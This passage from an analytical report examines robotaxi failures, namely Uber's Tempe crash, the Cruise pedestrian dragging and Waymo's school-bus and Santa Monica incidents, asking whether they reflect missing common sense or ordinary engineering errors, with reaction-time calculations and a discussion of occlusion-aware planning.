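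Braking at that moment would have narrowly avoided her. The robotaxi braked half a second later, for an obstacle it had not reliably identified. Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, since people take at least a second to react. But it concedes that some drivers would have responded as soon as the Nissan hit her. Koopman also points out that the robotaxi had been accelerating toward the crosswalk while she was still walking through its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived.

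What the car did after hitting her has no such excuse. It went wrong in four steps:

1. The woman was low on the ground and close to the bumper, where the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view. In a passage of Exponent's analysis that The Autopian quotes, only her raised leg, bent toward the next lane, was visible to the lidar just before the impact.
2. From these scattered detections, the program placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. Its collision detector therefore classified the crash as a side impact.
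3. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The side impact triggered a different maneuver, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabeled, so the program didn't accept the position as a stopping place and moved the car forward.

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again and reached 7.7 mph. Cruise staff in Arizona, who could advise the car remotely, connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

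Her feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the left side from the impact until the car stopped. The program briefly detected the legs but neither labeled nor tracked them. The car eventually stopped because her body was holding it back and a wheel began to slip, not because the program recognized a person. Without the slip, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

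Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at their first meeting. In the report it commissioned, Cruise conceded that its representatives had not explicitly mentioned the dragging there, though they said they had tried to show a video of it. The company then stopped driving nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and merged what was left with its work on driver assistance.

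### Were these failures of common sense?

The Tempe crash differs from a failure of object permanence because the woman was never out of sight and the car's sensors detected her until the end. The program failed to connect one detection with the next. It treated one person walking steadily as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, each with no history of movement.

Infants seem to make the opposite mistake. In a 1996 experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a toy truck come out from behind a screen, one at a time. The babies showed no surprise when the screen was lowered to reveal only one toy. At that age, they apparently rely more on where things are and how they move than on what kind of thing they are. Uber's program relied so heavily on the kind of thing that it ignored a nearly continuous path. It therefore lacked something that even young infants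 seem to have, which is closer to the core knowledge principle of continuity than to object permanence.

In the San Francisco crash, the person really was partly hidden. Koopman writes that the car's behavior was consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. This fits the last two seconds before the impact, when the program only intermittently detected a woman whom another car had just hit a few feet away. It fits what happened afterwards less well, because the program still had a position for whatever it had hit, although the position was wrong. Exponent also found that the unreliable label made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the program treats anything that isn't a vehicle like a pedestrian.

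Even if the program had been right and the woman had been lying beside the car, a human driver would not have driven on after a twentieth of a second. People stop after a collision to find out whether they have hurt someone, and they know that an injured person may be lying anywhere around the car. Exponent agrees that an attentive driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before moving. Cruise's design treated stopping as a question of where to leave the car. The main thing it lacked was contextual understanding, because pulling over keeps traffic moving after a scrape but is dangerous when someone may be lying in the road.

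### The case for ordinary engineering errors

Both crashes can also be described as results of design choices, without mentioning common sense. Uber chose to discard an object's history when its label changed and did not plan for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Cruise chose to let its cars pull over by themselves after some collisions. Koopman suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged that choice. Both companies later reversed these choices.

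Uber's new program kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian might cross the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new program recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking early enough to avoid her. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to a document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary".

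None of these corrections gives a car anything like a child's understanding of objects or people. Volvo's emergency braking also lacked that understanding, but it would probably have saved the woman in Tempe. This is a good argument that a car can avoid particular crashes without common sense.

The argument that nothing general was missing is weaker, because both companies checked their corrections against a crash they already knew about. Anyone who has read an accident report can add the rule that would have prevented that accident, but it is harder to have the rule beforehand. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Its operators regularly encountered people crossing between crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it. The company's employees therefore had the relevant knowledge, which learner drivers already have at their first lesson, but nobody had put it into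 the program.

The Cruise crash was harder to foresee. According to Koopman, some Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. This exact sequence is very rare, but a person doesn't have to foresee it to know that someone who was just hit a few feet away must still be close by.

If the crashes came from isolated design errors, a system without those errors should also keep track of a person who disappears behind a van, falls over, or carries something that makes the system mislabel them. If the systems lack a general expectation that people persist, similar crashes should continue, each with a different immediate cause and its own correction. Two crashes at two companies, five and a half years apart, are too few to show which explanation is right.

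Matched tests on a closed track would provide better evidence than waiting for more crashes. In one version, a dummy moves behind a parked van and stays there. In the other, it comes out on the far side and leaves the road. By the time the car reaches the van, the scene looks the same in both versions, but the dummy is still behind the van only in the first. A car that passes equally slowly in both may be slowing for vans, so the testers should measure the difference in speed. They would also have to vary how long the dummy stays hidden, what hides it and what it looks like, using arrangements that the developers haven't seen. Otherwise, a good result might not carry over to other scenes, just as V-JEPA scored near-perfectly on one set of videos but near chance on the next.

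### How trackers handle objects they can't see

Engineers had ways of tracking hidden objects long before either crash. Many times a second, a typical tracker predicts where each object on record should be, matches these predictions with the new detections, and corrects the records. If nothing matches a record, the tracker can keep it for a while and continue to predict the object's position from its last known speed.

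These predictions soon become vague. Someone who was walking at 1.5 meters per second when a van hid them could be anywhere within 3 meters of that spot after two seconds, and anywhere within 15 meters after ten. Designers must therefore decide when the tracker should delete its record of the person. The car will drive as if nobody were behind the van if the record is deleted too early, and will keep braking for people who left long ago if it is kept too long. Uber introduced its one-second delay because of a similar worry about unnecessary braking.

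Newer systems learn some of this from data. In 2021, researchers at the Toyota Research Institute and elsewhere trained a tracker with a built-in memory on simulated street scenes. The simulation records where every hidden car and person is, so training can correct the tracker even while an object is completely out of view. The same year, Tesla described a network that stores information from recent camera images, which helps it keep track of a car when another vehicle briefly blocks the view. Waymo has challenged outside researchers to predict where hidden vehicles will appear. Companies publish little about the trackers in the cars they operate, so these examples don't show how well robotaxis now handle hidden people.

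A longer memory would have helped in Tempe, where the woman's past movement was an excellent guide to what she would do next. It would have helped less in San Francisco, because trackers predict a pedestrian's position from the way pedestrians usually move, and these predictions fail when a car has just thrown the person into another lane.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car stay still until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under it, and that it normally wait for remote assistance. The program can do this without predicting where an injured person has gone. It needs only a record that a person was there a few seconds ago and a rule that a missing detection doesn't mean the person has left.

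## Robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

In 2025, Waymo robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In at least a dozen cases, the robotaxi had stopped for the bus, or begun to, before it drove on. This was a different kind of mistake from those in Tempe and San Francisco, where the software lost track of a person.

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. Some buses also have a crossing control arm, a long bar that swings out from the front bumper so that children must walk far enough ahead for the bus driver to see them. In Texas, drivers who approach a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and remain stopped. Other states have similar laws, but Education Week (2026) notes that they differ on whether cars must stop on four-lane roads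 or roads with a median.

A child who rides the bus knows why drivers must stop for it. Some of the children live across the road, the bus hides them from anyone driving past it, and the younger ones may not look. So all the drivers, including the bus driver, wait until the children are across. An approaching driver often can't see any child in the road and has to stop because one might be there. Drivers use much the same knowledge when they brake for a ball that rolls out between parked cars.

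### From one video to a recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and approached a stopped school bus from the right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first. It then turned slightly right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove down the road past its entire left side. On the way it passed the crossing control arm, close to students who were getting off, and then the stop arm.

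NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17, after news reports of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The city's school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor picks out likely violations from the video, and the district's police check them and mail a ticket to the vehicle's owner. By October the cameras had caught Waymo cars 12 times, NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports.

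In a letter to Waymo dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lawyers for the Austin Independent School District (ISD) counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had solved the problem. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo had "respectfully declined to stop operating".

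Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that new software was in place. The lawyers took this as proof that the software wasn't working. But according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update reached the cars gradually between November 5 and November 17, and the last of the 19 violations happened on or before November 14. The cars in those five cases may not have had the update yet, in which case Waymo's assurance was premature. It is harder to explain the four later violations that FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, because every car should have had the update by then.

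On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on December 5 and filed it on December 10, under the number 25E084. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company had finished updating their software three weeks before the filing, so no vehicle had to go to a garage, and the recall was mainly a formal record of the change.

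### Getting out of the bus's way

Waymo's recall report explains how the fault worked:

1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Another part of the program predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo had changed the prediction method in a software release dated August 20, which reached most of its cars in mid-September.
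3. With the new method, the program sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus, or of another priority vehicle.
4. An older feature of the program keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses and public buses. This feature set the car moving again while the bus's signals were still on.

The older feature makes sense with a city bus. If a car is blocking a city bus that is ready to leave its stop, the car should move. A school bus at the roadside looks much the same, as a large vehicle with people getting on or off. But while its red lights are flashing, it isn't about to leave, and a car that waits for it isn't in its way. The car was waiting, as the bus driver wanted, until the program moved it.

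The program detected the bus but misinterpreted what it was there to do. A car that had not detected the bus would have had no reason to stop for it. This is a failure of contextual understanding, comparable to treating a ball on a residential street like one that has fallen off a truck on a motorway. The program had one rule for stopping at school buses and another for not blocking them, and it treated the two as conflicting. Someone who knows why the first rule exists would see no conflict, because the bus can't leave while children may be crossing, so a car that waits isn't holding it up.

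Waymo's new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying put for a school bus with its signals on. The update also included other improvements around school buses, which Waymo doesn't describe. Its report doesn't mention any correction to the prediction method, so an updated car may still calculate that it is blocking the bus and wait anyway. That is sensible engineering, since waiting too long behind a school bus does very little harm. But because the remedy is about school buses, it might not help with a city bus that is standing still while one of its passengers crosses in front of it.

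The report also plays down the danger by pointing out that no collisions occurred and that the cars' sensors were fully able to detect pedestrians as the cars passed the buses. This is some reassurance about children the sensors could detect, but the rule exists largely to protect children who are still hidden behind or in front of the bus when a car comes past.

The account comes only from Waymo, and it doesn't cover every violation the cameras recorded. Waymo links 12 tickets to this fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Austin had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause or never led to a ticket. Austin's count also begins on August 19, about a month before the faulty release reached most of the cars.

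Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's buses, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all. His comparison fits the recall report, because a driver at a stop sign stops and then goes, but the cars that never began to stop don't fit it. They must have gone wrong earlier, perhaps in detecting the bus or its signals. Poor visibility may also have contributed to the Atlanta incident, because the car approached from the right and a stop arm is on the left.

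### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented incident happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the remedy. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings, based partly on the bus's cameras.

At about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, and this is what happened next:

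1. The Waymo car stopped. No other vehicle had yet stopped for the bus.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service through which a distant person gives a driverless car information or advice. Its question was "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
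5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them presumably with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

In this incident, the Waymo car stopped for the school bus before anyone else did, and it drove on only after a person wrongly told it that there was nothing to wait for. At least four human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo car did, although they had almost certainly known about school buses since childhood. They didn't use what they knew, like the new drivers who could have explained that a truck may hide a pedestrian but didn't look for one. This incident therefore doesn't fit a contrast between people who know why one waits for a school bus and machines that don't.

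The incident doesn't show that the program understood the situation either. The bus was showing its signals in broad daylight, yet the program needed help with a question that any of the waiting students could have answered. It already had enough evidence to stop, but it gave more weight to a one-word answer sent from more than a thousand miles away.

The question was also narrow, covering only the type of vehicle and its lights, so the assistant could answer it without thinking about children. The NTSB hasn't yet reported what the assistant could see or why they answered "No". A wrong "no" was a much more serious mistake than a wrong "yes", which would have delayed an empty car by a minute at most.

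In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, federal investigators at NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote assistance played around stopped school buses. They also asked what criteria the program or an assistant uses to decide that a car may go ahead.

The January 12 incident therefore looks like a different failure from the one in the recall report. The car stayed where it was, as the remedy was meant to ensure, until it received the wrong answer. The NTSB began investigating the Austin incidents later that month and expected to take 12 to 14 months.

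### How often people do the same

Education Week cites an estimate that human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year in the United States, based on surveys by an association of state officials. Hafezizadeh says the Austin district had 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras and has a little over 7,000 now. In a statement reported in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo congratulates the district on reducing human violations from "10,000+ a year" and says it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers.

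Next to 10,000 violations, two dozen look like nothing. But Austin has vastly more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals can't show which are safer around school buses. A fair comparison needs rates per encounter, meaning the number of violations divided by the number of times a vehicle came upon a stopped school bus with its signals on. If $v$ is the number of violations and $e$ the number of encounters, for Waymo's cars ($W$) and human drivers ($H$), then Waymo's cars do better when

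$$\frac{v_W}{e_W} < \frac{v_H}{e_H}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{e_W}{e_H} > \frac{v_W}{v_H}$$

The cameras supply the right-hand side. By mid-January, FOX 7 Austin reports, the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo's cars since August and more than 7,000 in all. Dividing 24 by 7,000 gives about 1/290. So over those five months, Waymo's cars did better than people only if they had more than one encounter with a stopped Austin school bus for every 290 that human drivers had. (Hafezizadeh seems to mean 7,000 a year. If the five-month total was really lower, Waymo's cars would need an even larger share of the encounters.)

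Nobody seems to have published that share. A comparison in School Transportation News gives one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles and one for every four Waymo cars, so Waymo's rate is about 65 times as high. But these rates are per vehicle, and a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. NHTSA's figures of about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week work out to 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four or five times what a typical American car covers. Adjusted for distance, Waymo's rate is about 15 times as high.

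Some of the remaining difference must also come from where and when the cars drive. At one violation per 263 vehicles, about 7,000 violations would imply some 1.8 million vehicles, about as many as in a whole metropolitan region. Many of those cars probably go for weeks without meeting one of the district's buses, while robotaxis work in the city itself. But commuters drive at the hours when the buses run. A factor of 15 is a lot to explain this way, so the Austin figures for that autumn seem to count against Waymo's claim, though they are too rough to refute it.

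Waymo evidently has the numbers to settle the matter. It told CBS News that its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the country. According to the recall report, its engineers found the fault while studying a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and its safety board looked at rates for human drivers before deciding on the recall. NHTSA asked in December 2025 how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. No answer appears to be public. On the website where it compares its safety record with that of human drivers, Waymo reports miles driven, including 21 million driverless miles in Austin through June 2026. Miles are a poor substitute for a count of encounters, because robotaxis also drive at night, when they may not meet any school buses.

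"The Waymos were not learning," Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026). He compared them with human drivers. About 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket, while Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses.

The 98% figure is weaker evidence of human learning than it appears. If only about one vehicle in 263 is caught, a driver who learned nothing from a first ticket would still probably not get a second within a few months. Waymo is also the registered owner of a whole fleet, so after its first ticket, a ticket for any of its cars counts as a repeat. A fall from more than 10,000 violations a year to about 7,000 would be better evidence that people learn from tickets, if the two figures cover the same length of time.

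However, Pickford is right on the more basic point that a Waymo car can't learn from a ticket. A human driver who gets one in the mail can think about why the rule exists and behave differently at the next bus, but the whole Waymo fleet repeats the same mistake until engineers find the cause and change the program. That change then reaches thousands of cars within two weeks, while a ticket reaches only one driver.

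### Did the remedy work?

Austin's tickets suggest that the cars improved. The district counted 19 violations in the roughly 12 weeks up to November 14. By early March, nearly 16 weeks later, it had issued 25 tickets in total, only about six more. School holidays account for some of the difference. Waymo has described the change as a "material improvement".

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem and can lead to a demand for another recall, but opening one is not a finding that the remedy failed. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. NHTSA wants to know what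 caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The remedy could have made incidents much rarer even though most of them came after it. The faulty release had been in most of the cars for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost 51 weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query. If incidents had become 80% rarer per week, there would still have been slightly more of them in the second period than in the first. Waymo was also driving more. It had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, and its website lists 271 million driverless miles through June 2026.

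NHTSA's count doesn't match Austin's, in which most violations came before the update was complete. The agency must be including incidents from other places or incidents that never led to a ticket, or leaving out some of Austin's. NHTSA's total is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post, reports that the filing lists only eight Austin citations and withholds the numbers Waymo supplied.

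Waymo's reply also leaves much open. Schools were closed for part of the time since March, and a car gets a ticket only if a camera or an officer records the violation. According to Waymo's own report, the first known case of the fault, on September 22, did not result in a ticket.

Whether Waymo's remedy worked depends more on what caused the later incidents than on how many there were. If the cars were still trying to get out of the bus's way, the remedy didn't do what Waymo described. If the incidents had other causes, the remedy may have worked, and the cars can go wrong at a school bus in several ways. The known details of individual cases point toward other causes. On January 12, the car waited until an assistant gave it a wrong answer. On December 19, a car appeared to slow down without fully stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's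 *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

Waymo's engineers also seem to have suspected that the cars had trouble recognizing the signals. In early December they took two cars to a parking lot and spent four hours with seven buses of different makes that the district had lined up. Waymo said it was collecting data on various light patterns and conditions.

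As with the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, we can't tell from a few incidents whether the program lacks a general grasp of the situation or has several separate bugs. Testing the cars on unfamiliar variations would help, such as children getting off a bus with broken lights, or a crossing guard holding back traffic beside a bus with no signals on. A driver who understands the rule would wait in both cases.

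The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports two further Waymo recalls, filed on November 19, 2026. One concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. It is unclear whether the program dropped the officer's instruction when it could no longer detect the officer. If it did, that would be closer to a failure of object permanence than anything Waymo has described in the school bus incidents.

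## A child struck near a school: foresight and reaction time

None of the Waymo cars that drove past school buses in Austin hit anyone. But on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the car reacted quickly enough to hit her much less hard than an attentive human driver would have. Federal regulators are asking whether the car should have expected children there and been more cautious before she came into view.

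### What happened on 24th Street

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings, based partly on video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 in the morning, five vehicles were waiting in line at a stop sign by the school. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through its right rear door and went toward its front. She crossed the road quickly, passing between that vehicle and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV, stopped ahead of it.

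The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) with nobody inside. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far curb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, so it didn't set off again by itself as the Cruise robotaxi had.

The first official account was NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB described the SUV as waiting in a line of traffic.

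This difference affects what a driver could have expected. People double-park for many reasons, but a line of cars beside an elementary school at half past eight on a Friday very likely has children in it about to get out. NHTSA also mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby, and the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. To someone who knows what happens at drop-off time, the line of cars is as good a sign of a child as a ball rolling into the street.

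The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before it. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is plausible, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But the Waymo had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up, and the NTSB doesn't say how fast it was going inside the zone. (Newton also credits the NTSB with concluding that the car did not behave recklessly. The preliminary findings contain no such conclusion.)

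### Waymo's attentive driver

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, according to its model, "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's findings confirm the initial speed and the braking but give no speed at impact, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures come only from Waymo.

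The 14 mph comes from a model called NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo (2022) introduced this approach as a way to estimate how quickly an attentive person responds when a crash is imminent. It works roughly like this:

1. An analyst studies the recording and marks when the scene first departs from what a driver would expect, and when the danger has become clear.
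2. The model converts these times into a response time, which is longer if the danger becomes clear gradually. According to slides by Waymo's Trent Victor, researchers fitted the model to people who were unimpaired and had their eyes on the road.
3. A simulation puts this driver in the car's place, applies the brakes after the response time, and computes the speed at contact.

If the car is traveling at speed $v_0$ when the child appears a distance $D$ ahead, the driver takes a time $t$ to react, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate $a$, the speed at contact is

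$$v_{\text{contact}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2a\,(D - v_0 t)}$$

If the car covers the whole distance before the driver reacts, it hits the child at $v_0$. If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

In one way this model driver is a demanding standard, since real drivers get tired and look at their phones. The Robot Report describes a test in which Waymo simulated fatal crashes that real drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The model driver avoided 62% of them and Waymo's system avoided 75%.

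But "this same situation" presumably means that the person arrives at the same place at the same 17 mph. The comparison then assumes an attentive driver but begins only when the girl appears, so it leaves out any precautions the driver might have taken earlier because of the school and the line of cars.

### A slower approach

HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* questions whether 17 mph was a responsible speed there, regardless of the posted limit. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given how close it was to a school at drop-off time. It is also examining how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to speed limits.

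A simple calculation shows how much the approach speed could matter. Suppose that a person takes 1 second to react and a machine 0.3 seconds, and that either car then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The distance needed to stop is

$$d = v_0 t + \frac{v_0^2}{2a}$$

Under these assumptions, a machine that slows from 17 to 6 mph before contact must have been about 5.9 meters from the child when she appeared. The last column of the table gives the speed at which each driver would reach her from that distance. None of these values was measured in the crash.

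| Driver | Approach speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 5.9 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 17 mph | 6.4 m | 6 mph |
| Person | 17 mph | 11.7 m | 17 mph |
| Person | 10 mph | 5.9 m | About 0 |
| Machine | 10 mph | 2.8 m | Stops 3 m short |

The second row suggests that Waymo did not underestimate how quickly people react. A driver who took a full second to react would still be going 17 mph at contact. To hit the child at 14 mph, as Waymo estimated a human would, a driver would have to react in about 0.6 seconds.

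The third row supports the objection. A person who had slowed to 10 mph would have stopped about where the girl was, despite reacting more than three times as slowly as the machine. That driver would also have taken about 1.6 seconds to get there instead of 1.0. The girl was crossing from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had nearly cleared its path, and a little more time might have been enough for her to get clear. The machine wouldn't have had to slow to 10 mph, because from 15 mph, the limit 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped in 5.2 meters.

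Many drivers would not have slowed to 10 mph. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, and even experienced drivers often failed to look for hidden pedestrians in the simulator experiments on hazard anticipation. So Waymo may well be right that its car did better than a typical human driver would have. But NHTSA is asking how much caution the place required, and that comparison doesn't answer it.

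### Why crash figures can't separate the two

The fast-reacting machine at 17 mph needs 6.4 meters to stop, and the careful person at 10 mph needs 5.9, so over many such encounters they would hit children about equally often. The person slowed down because a child might be there, while the machine may have had no representation of a hidden child. Because fast reactions can make up for missing foresight, a good crash record doesn't show whether a system has foresight or only reacts quickly.

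The child is equally safe whether the car stops because of foresight or fast reactions. When there is room to brake, fast reactions improve safety, and a system that has them needs less foresight to be as safe as a person. But they help much less when the child appears closer. If she steps out 3 meters ahead, the machine travelling at 17 mph hits her at about 15 mph, while the person driving at 10 mph hits her at 10 mph.

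Fast reactions don't help if the sensors never detect anything to react to. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a neighborhood cat called KitKat in late 2025. Video shows that the cat was under the car for several seconds before the car pulled away, and that a woman was crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. A driver couldn't have seen the cat from the seat either, but a person crouching beside a waiting car is usually a sign that something is wrong.

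A better test of foresight is how fast a car goes before anyone appears. Testers could compare its speed past a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time with its speed past a similar line on a Sunday. A system that slows only after it detects a child should pass both at the same speed.

### A model driver that can anticipate

In June 2026, Waymo announced the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology to succeed NIEON. Waymo (2026) says the new model can also represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict, which the 14-mph comparison leaves out. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) also describes this as the biggest difference between the two models. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a new estimate for the Santa Monica crash.

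Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works:

1. It estimates where another vehicle is from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. It can't detect growth that is too slow for a person to notice.
2. It generates many possible paths for that vehicle. At first it favors paths that obey the rules of the road, and it relaxes this preference if the vehicle starts to break them.
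3. It checks how well its current plan suits these possible futures. The worse the plan looks, the faster a running total, which stands for the driver's surprise, goes up.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the best one it finds.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked hard. The model took 0.6 seconds to perceive this and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to react. Moving the foot from one pedal to the other took 0.2 seconds more, so its car began to slow after 1.4 seconds. When the gap to the car ahead was short, the model responded in about 1 second, the figure used for a person in the table above.

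The model also makes some of the mistakes people make. In a driving simulator, most people crashed when an oncoming car headed straight at them at a shallow angle, apparently because they couldn't tell which way it would go. The model crashed in 82.3% of its runs of that scenario. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6%, so the limit they had put on its planning caused some of the crashes.

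They fitted the model to two situations, then tested it on a third with the same settings. In all three, the danger was another vehicle. None included a pedestrian, let alone one hidden between cars, so these results don't show how well the model would represent a careful driver near a school.

The researchers also gave the model separate rules of the road for each situation, such as that cars stay in their lanes. To make the model slow down beside a line of cars at drop-off time, someone would presumably have to add the expectation that children get out and cross the road. The model could then show how a driver with that expectation would behave, but not whether real drivers have it.

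### Planning for a person who may be there

Driving programs can slow down for people they haven't detected. Engineers call this occlusion-aware planning, and it usually has four steps:

1. The program uses the sensor readings and a map to work out which parts of the road and sidewalk are out of view.
2. It places imaginary people there. A cautious version assumes that someone is at the edge of every hidden area and about to run out. Another version scatters many possible people over the hidden areas, each with a position, a speed and a probability.
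3. As the car moves, the program also moves these imaginary people and deletes any who would now be in plain view if they existed.
4. It chooses a speed at which the car could stop for them, or weighs the chance of hitting one against the delay.

This gives a program something like object permanence, and goes further by allowing for people the program has never detected. The third step also lets the program use earlier observations. If a stretch of sidewalk was empty a moment ago and nobody could have reached it since, it is still empty, even if a van now blocks the view. In 2022, José Manuel Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues built a planner that works this way. In simulations, it got their car through intersections significantly faster without making it less safe.

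Ming-Yuan Yu and colleagues at the University of Michigan had tested a planner of the second kind in 2019, also in simulation, on intersections from real maps with up to five other vehicles. It had 4.8 times fewer collisions than a baseline method. The hidden road users were vehicles, which are easier to predict than children because they mostly follow lanes. In 2024, Johan Engström and colleagues applied the approach behind the Reference Driver to driving past an object that blocks the view. Their model driver became more cautious without a special rule for hidden areas. Schumann and colleagues built on that work.

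How much such a planner should slow down depends on how fast it can react. If a child could appear a distance $d$ ahead, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is

$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t\right)$$

For $d$ = 6 meters and the same assumptions as before, this speed is about 10 mph for the person and 16 mph for the machine. A machine that fully expected a child to come out 6 meters ahead would have had reason to drive only about 1 mph slower than the Waymo did. So neither the Waymo's speed of 17 mph nor its hard braking proves whether the program had foresight.

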